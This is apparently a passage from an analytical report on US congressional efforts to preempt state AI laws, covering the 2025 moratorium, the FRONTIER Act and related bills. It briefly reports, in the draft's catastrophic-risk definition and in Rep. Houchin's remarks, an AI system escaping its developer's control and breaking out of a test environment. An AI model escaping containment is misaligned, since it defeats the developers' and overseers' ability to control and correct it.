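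Supporters mainly argued from the cost of compliance, saying that startups would have to deal with 50 sets of rules that larger companies could afford to follow. In a statement that John Joyce read for him, Guthrie said that legislators across the country had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January. Obernolte made the same argument when answering the charge that the ban was a giveaway to Big Tech, saying it would protect "two innovators in a garage". Marc Bhargava, an investor at the venture capital firm General Catalyst, said he had seen the problem himself when his digital-asset startup had to compete across states with a larger company that had more lawyers.

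The evidence for these costs was thin. When Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked for data on the cost of a patchwork, Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had none for the states, because many of the laws were not yet in force. He offered an estimate of €330,000 for complying with one element of the European Union's AI Act. The count of 1,000 bills also exaggerates the burden, since most bills never pass. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that the moratorium's defeat left nearly 100 state AI laws in force. Many of the proposed bills would also cost most startups little, since about half dealt with deepfakes, according to Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

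Opponents also made a weak argument on this point. Public Citizen's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Is Dangerous and Reckless*, a statement the consumer group submitted for the hearing, cited OpenAI's $300 billion valuation and Anthropic's $61.5 billion valuation as proof that state rules had not held back innovation. Those valuations provide little evidence about small companies or about laws that had yet to take effect.

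Competition with China came up repeatedly. Bilirakis and Guthrie warned that the United States could lose its lead if it regulated heavily, and Bhargava estimated that many Chinese models were 85 to 90 percent of the way to the best American ones. Lori Trahan objected that Europe's shortage of large technology companies had more to do with research funding, immigration and bankruptcy law than with regulation. Bhargava accepted that all of these mattered but thought regulation had also held Europe back. Kak questioned the comparison with Europe, because state laws on scams or deepfakes have little in common with the European act.

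Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the fullest case for the moratorium. He argued that AI is an interstate market and that Congress had protected such markets before, notably with the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. States would remain free to pass technology-neutral rules. The 1998 law is a much narrower precedent, since it stopped certain taxes on the internet and left states free to regulate it in other ways.

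#### The missing federal rule

In remarks that Kim Schrier read out for him, Pallone objected mainly that Republicans were suspending state laws "without any proposed replacement". He cited the bipartisan House AI Task Force, which Obernolte had chaired in 2024. Its report had recommended that Congress study preemption and define it precisely, but the moratorium did neither. Guthrie pointed to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed two days earlier, as a federal law aimed at a specific harm. It requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes, but does not deal with lending, hiring or health care.

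Kak argued that existing laws often come too late. She described the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, and said no lawsuit could remedy such a harm. She also cited an algorithm that cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and another that falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. State agencies ran both systems, so although these cases support the need for rules on AI, they are weaker evidence that states can be trusted to write them.

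Thierer and Evans quoted Colorado Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had signed the state's AI Act in 2024 while warning that it would create a "complex compliance regime". Kak replied that the act mainly requires disclosures and impact assessments, which she considered basic. Polis later endorsed the federal moratorium. His regret is good evidence that a state can pass an AI law before working out how to apply it, but he had also called for a "cohesive Federal approach", which the moratorium did not contain.

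Members disagreed about whether the ban would push Congress to act. Obernolte said that nobody wanted it to last ten years and that he would prefer "months, not years", but that the long period was meant to get everyone to negotiate. He blamed the failure of federal privacy legislation on states that had become attached to their own laws, and wanted to act on AI before that happened again. Trahan agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, but thought the ban would give Congress another reason to delay.

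The history of the privacy bills supports both Obernolte's account and Trahan's prediction. California's resistance helped stop the 2022 bill, which fits Obernolte's account, but House Republican leaders did much to stop the 2024 one. Trahan's prediction is stronger because companies that had already secured ten years without state AI rules would have had little reason to support federal ones.

Obernolte counted Bhargava as a supporter with caveats, but Bhargava's support for a national standard was far from support for a moratorium. He wanted federal rules to replace the patchwork of state laws, and warned that having no guardrails could cause "real societal harm". He told Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, that the government could require companies to publish basic documentation on their models, as long as the requirement was minimal.

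### The two coalitions

Large technology companies were the moratorium's most powerful supporters. It was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks backed it. The companies' support shows that larger firms also expected to benefit, though it does not disprove Obernolte's argument about startups. The business letters in the hearing record came from TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council, two technology trade groups, and from local organizations such as the Nebraska Chamber of Commerce and the Pittsburgh Technology Council. The National Multifamily Housing Council, which represents apartment owners, also wrote. Its members had a direct interest because San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis had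 banned using algorithms to set rents.

The opposition included Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, EPIC and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The record also includes *Open Markets Lambasts House Committee’s Blank Check to Silicon Valley Oligarchs*, a statement from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. State officials probably mattered more, because many were Republicans. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, told the subcommittee that 40 state attorneys general had written to object. The Transparency Coalition noted that 260 Republican state legislators, 259 Democrats and one independent signed a joint letter against the ban in early June.

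### Cruz's rewrite

The Senate's Byrd rule limits reconciliation bills to budget matters. Any senator can object to a provision that breaks the rule, and the presiding officer decides on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on procedure. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats. The House moratorium looked vulnerable because its link to the budget was slight. Obernolte had argued that spending $500 million on federal AI made no sense while state laws interfered with the technology, but the moratorium itself neither raised nor spent money. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who wanted a single federal rule, doubted the moratorium would survive.

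Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision in June to give it a budgetary effect. His version made a ten-year pause on state AI laws a condition of receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays for internet connections in underserved areas. The House text would have displaced state laws outright, while Cruz's version let a state keep enforcing its laws if it gave up the money. Cruz also reduced the amount at stake from the program's $42 billion to $500 million, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, and the parliamentarian let the provision proceed.

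The broadband condition solved the procedural problem but created political opposition. Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators objected that their own states had useful AI laws and that the pause endangered popular internet grants. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which had passed the ELVIS Act, was one of the most prominent opponents.

Over the last weekend in June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted certain state laws, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. Cruz said the deal protected children and the rights of creative artists. But critics pointed out that states could still lose the ability to enforce rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to PBS. A company could have used that phrase to challenge the laws Blackburn wanted to protect. She withdrew her support on 30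 June and joined Cantwell, Ed Markey and Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the provision.

### The 99–1 vote

The Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it. Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reported that the Senate passed the rest of the bill 51–50 later that day. Trump signed it on 4 July without the moratorium.

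The tally makes opposition to preemption look greater than it was. Cruz voted to remove his own provision after the compromise collapsed, and said that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". By then the amendment was certain to pass, so a senator who favored the moratorium had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Moreno, who had said that the country could not have "a patchwork of 50 states", also voted to remove it.

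The vote was still a defeat. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to remove it, and Cruz evidently could not keep Republican defections below four. Therefore, probably between 51 and 99 senators truly objected to this moratorium, and fewer objected to preemption of any kind.

Blackburn was not in that smaller group. In a statement to MeriTalk, she said that states had to remain free to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation", and gave the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal privacy framework as examples. Cantwell also wanted a national AI framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, and in 2024 she had co-written a privacy bill that would have displaced many state laws. Both senators rejected a moratorium that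 would have blocked state laws without setting federal rules in their place.

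## New preemption proposals, July 2025 to December 2026

After the 99–1 vote, Republican leaders looked for another bill that Congress had to pass. In November 2025 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, and President Trump publicly backed the idea. Unlike a reconciliation bill, the defense bill can be filibustered, and ending a filibuster takes 60 Senate votes, so Republicans needed Democratic support. They had no agreed federal rules to offer in return. In early December Scalise dropped the plan and said he would look for another bill.

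Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. A president cannot displace state laws without authority from Congress, so the order pressured states in other ways. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, much as Cruz had proposed. In the order, Trump also asked White House officials to recommend legislation preempting state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. That legislation was supposed to exempt state child-safety laws.

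The White House published its framework on 20 March 2026, asking Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, keep states' general laws in force and avoid creating a new federal AI regulator. Guthrie and other House leaders promised to turn it into law. But the most detailed texts came from two subcommittee members, Obernolte and Trahan, and neither text began as a committee bill.

### The Great American AI Act

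Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June with two other Republicans and two other Democrats (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Section 121 of the draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would bar states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before releasing a model, such as choosing training objectives, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

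States could still regulate the sale and use of AI products after release. Their general laws and common-law remedies would also still apply. The preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

In exchange, the draft put duties on companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, they would have to:

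- publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- hire a federally licensed auditor to check their compliance and judge whether their safeguards were adequate

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in certain ways, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. Violations could cost $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal rules.

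Many of these duties were already in California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, which has the same revenue threshold and reporting deadlines. The main addition was the licensed audit. IAPP's *A view from DC* described the federal regime as arguably stronger than the state ones, but noted that no federal agency could veto a model's release. The standard for auditors was also loose. Safeguards would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model could pass with a higher risk.

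Some of the draft's ideas came from the December 2024 report of the House AI Task Force, which Obernolte led with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The report called for a precise definition of preemption, noted that Congress could preempt some state laws and not others, and advised legislating in small steps. Section 121 follows that advice more closely than the 2025 moratorium did, because it covers only one stage of the AI life cycle and expires after three years. The draft's education provisions refer directly to the task force's recommendations. The licensed audits depart more from the report, since the task force generally preferred to let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields.

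Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Industry groups, labor and civil society organizations also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

The same six members introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. They left out the workforce and research programs and rewrote the rules for developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides companies into three tiers, and companies in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below them.

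| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance |
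| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Have a licensed auditor report on the adequacy of its safeguards at least every six months |

The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce a power that was not in the June draft, to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals possible. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground.

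Section 9 contains the new preemption clause, which has no expiration date but covers fewer subjects than the June draft. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, related outside audits, or incident reporting. They could still enforce generally applicable laws, regulate companies and people that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies' AI.

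The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The bill does not define "new," which makes their preemption less certain. The word could cover any duty beyond those in federal law, which would fit the summary, or only duties that states create after the bill becomes law, in which case all three laws might survive. Congress could remove the ambiguity by deleting "new."

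The incident-reporting clause is also broader than the sponsors' description of the bill suggests. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and lists catastrophic incidents only as examples. The clause could therefore preempt a state law requiring chatbot developers to report cases in which their products encouraged adults to harm themselves, even though such cases are far below the bill's threshold for catastrophe. A law limited to minors would not be preempted.

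### California's training-data law under the two texts

California's AB 2013 shows how much narrower the FRONTIER Act is. The law requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of a system's training data before offering the system to Californians. The summary must state, among other things, where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information.

Trahan's office said the June draft would preempt AB 2013 and part of SB 942, another California law, on identifying AI-generated content, according to Roll Call. That reading is plausible because AB 2013 singles out AI and concerns how developers train their models. California could reasonably have replied that the law regulates what a company publishes when it offers a product, not which data it may train on, and that the draft spared state laws on the "offering" of AI products. A court would have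 had to decide whether requiring developers to describe their training counts as regulating it.

AB 2013 should survive under the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers disclosures about a model's training only if they relate to assessing, monitoring, communicating or mitigating catastrophic risk, and AB 2013 deals mainly with issues such as copyright and privacy. A developer could argue that training data helps outsiders judge whether a model knows how to make a weapon, and courts have sometimes read "relates to" broadly, as in the *Morales* airline case. But almost any fact about a model could bear on its risks, so reading the phrase that broadly would make the bill's limit nearly meaningless.

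### Objections and replies

The main difficulty with the June draft was the line between development and use. Developers largely decide during training how a chatbot will respond to a suicidal user. A state rule on those responses would regulate a product in use, but complying with it could require different training. Lawyers and reporters disagreed even about the laws the draft was most likely to affect. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt all three state frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner reported that it would spare the Illinois law. The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this problem by listing subjects instead of separating development from use.

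In both texts, preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, but important federal duties would start later. Under the June draft, the first licensed audits would have been due after a year, and both preemption and the audit requirement would have expired after three. Companies would have received three years of relief from state laws on AI development for about two years of audits.

The gap in the FRONTIER Act could be longer for the largest companies. Safety frameworks and yearly compliance audits would start a year after enactment, so California could lose the power to enforce its framework requirement before the federal one began. The six-monthly assessments would start a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first auditor able to take on a client, and the bill sets no deadline for that license. Delaying preemption until the federal duties took effect would close the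 gap, but neither text does so.

The federal office that would run the system is another weak point, because a ceiling is much harder to justify if the federal agency behind it cannot do its job. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes how little the bill does to set up the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The position appears in the definitions and is appointed by the Secretary, but it has no dedicated budget. The June draft had given similar work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing Commerce Department body, and authorized $100 million a year for it.

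Critics also objected to limiting what states could do later. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner. Dropping the three-year limit strengthened this objection, although the preemption now covers less. The Under Secretary could raise but not lower the computing and spending thresholds, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to bring those models under the federal rules.

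Two further objections concern accountability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public, presumably including employees, could report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary, but the bill omits the June draft's protection against retaliation. Both the bill and the draft would make licensed auditors immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, so a careless auditor would not be liable to the people harmed.

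*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) contains the sponsors' replies. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed that the federal duties would fall on only a handful of companies. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had backed the June draft to develop a better bill, and that advice from researchers and civil society had produced one. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but said Congress needed something it could pass. Erin Houchin pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week, and said such incidents should not be kept secret.

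Peters had some evidence for his claim. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, welcomed the narrower preemption and the auditing rules after having been concerned about the June draft. Houchin's example supports federal incident reporting but does not show why states should be barred from requiring their own reports. To justify that limit, the sponsors relied on the familiar argument against a patchwork of state laws. That argument is stronger here than it was for the moratorium, because only a few companies build these models and they release them nationwide.

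### Trahan's revision

On 19 November 2026, about two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan revised the proposal to make the federal rules a floor instead of a ceiling. States could keep stricter laws on catastrophic risk and pass new ones. In July she had said the bill would give developers "a single, clear national standard", which a floor cannot guarantee. Her revision resolves the objection about future state laws and makes the timing gap much less important, since state duties could continue while the federal office got started. It also removes the main reason for companies and many Republicans to accept the federal duties.

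| Text | Duration of preemption | State laws reached | Federal duty in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, House text (May 2025) | Ten years | Most laws specifically regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | None |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Three years | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | Safety frameworks, incident reports and licensed audits for developers above $500 million in revenue |
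| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | No end date | "New" duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, related audits and incident reports | Duties in three tiers, plus federal emergency orders |
| Trahan's revision (November 2026) | No ceiling | Stricter state laws survive | A national minimum |

### Children's safety and chatbots

The FRONTIER Act, like Trump's executive order, would leave states free to protect children from AI. The committee's own bills on children's safety would give states less freedom to do so. On 11 December 2025, the day Trump signed the order, the subcommittee marked up a large group of these bills, including the SAFE Bots Act, by Houchin and Jake Auchincloss, and Bilirakis's version of the Kids Online Safety Act. The SAFE Bots Act would require chatbots to tell minors they are talking to an AI and to direct them to help in a crisis.

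Members of both parties wanted to protect children online, so they disagreed mainly about how far the federal rules should go and whether they should override state ones. Bilirakis's bill would displace state laws that relate to its provisions, broad wording that also appears in the SECURE Data Act. The Senate version, by Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would let states give minors greater protection. Unlike the House version, it also includes a duty of care, which requires platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors.

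Democrats objected that this would replace stronger state laws with weaker federal ones. Republicans answered that children should have the same protection in every state and that companies needed one set of rules. Uniform rules would help children in states that have done little, but a federal minimum would help them just as much without reducing protection in other states. The better argument for barring stricter state laws is that state rules can conflict, for example if states require different methods of checking age. That would justify preempting state rules on those methods, but not every state law related to the bill.

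The dispute continued at the full committee's markup on 5 March 2026, where Republicans advanced a package of children's safety measures over Democratic objections. A bipartisan agreement was announced in June.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act had an easier path through the same committee in 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish the intimate images it covers without the person's consent, and it requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces the removal rule. The act has no clause displacing state laws, so states can still prosecute offenders and let victims sue. The full committee approved it 49–1, and the House passed it 409–2. The absence of preemption spared members the argument that divided them over the broader children's bills, but it cannot explain the whole margin, because the act was also narrow and the conduct it targeted had few defenders.

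### The 2026 election and the committee

The House referred H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action in early September. A week later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Like the SECURE Data Act, H.R. 9925 will expire on 3 January unless it becomes law first.

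When Democrats take control of the House, Pallone is likely to chair the full committee again. The subcommittee will need a new Democratic leader because Schakowsky did not run for re-election. Given Pallone's positions on the moratorium and on privacy, a bill that displaces stronger state laws will struggle to get a markup. Trahan's revision fits those positions better than her July bill did, but it would still need Trump's signature, and his administration has spent a year asking Congress to restrain the states.
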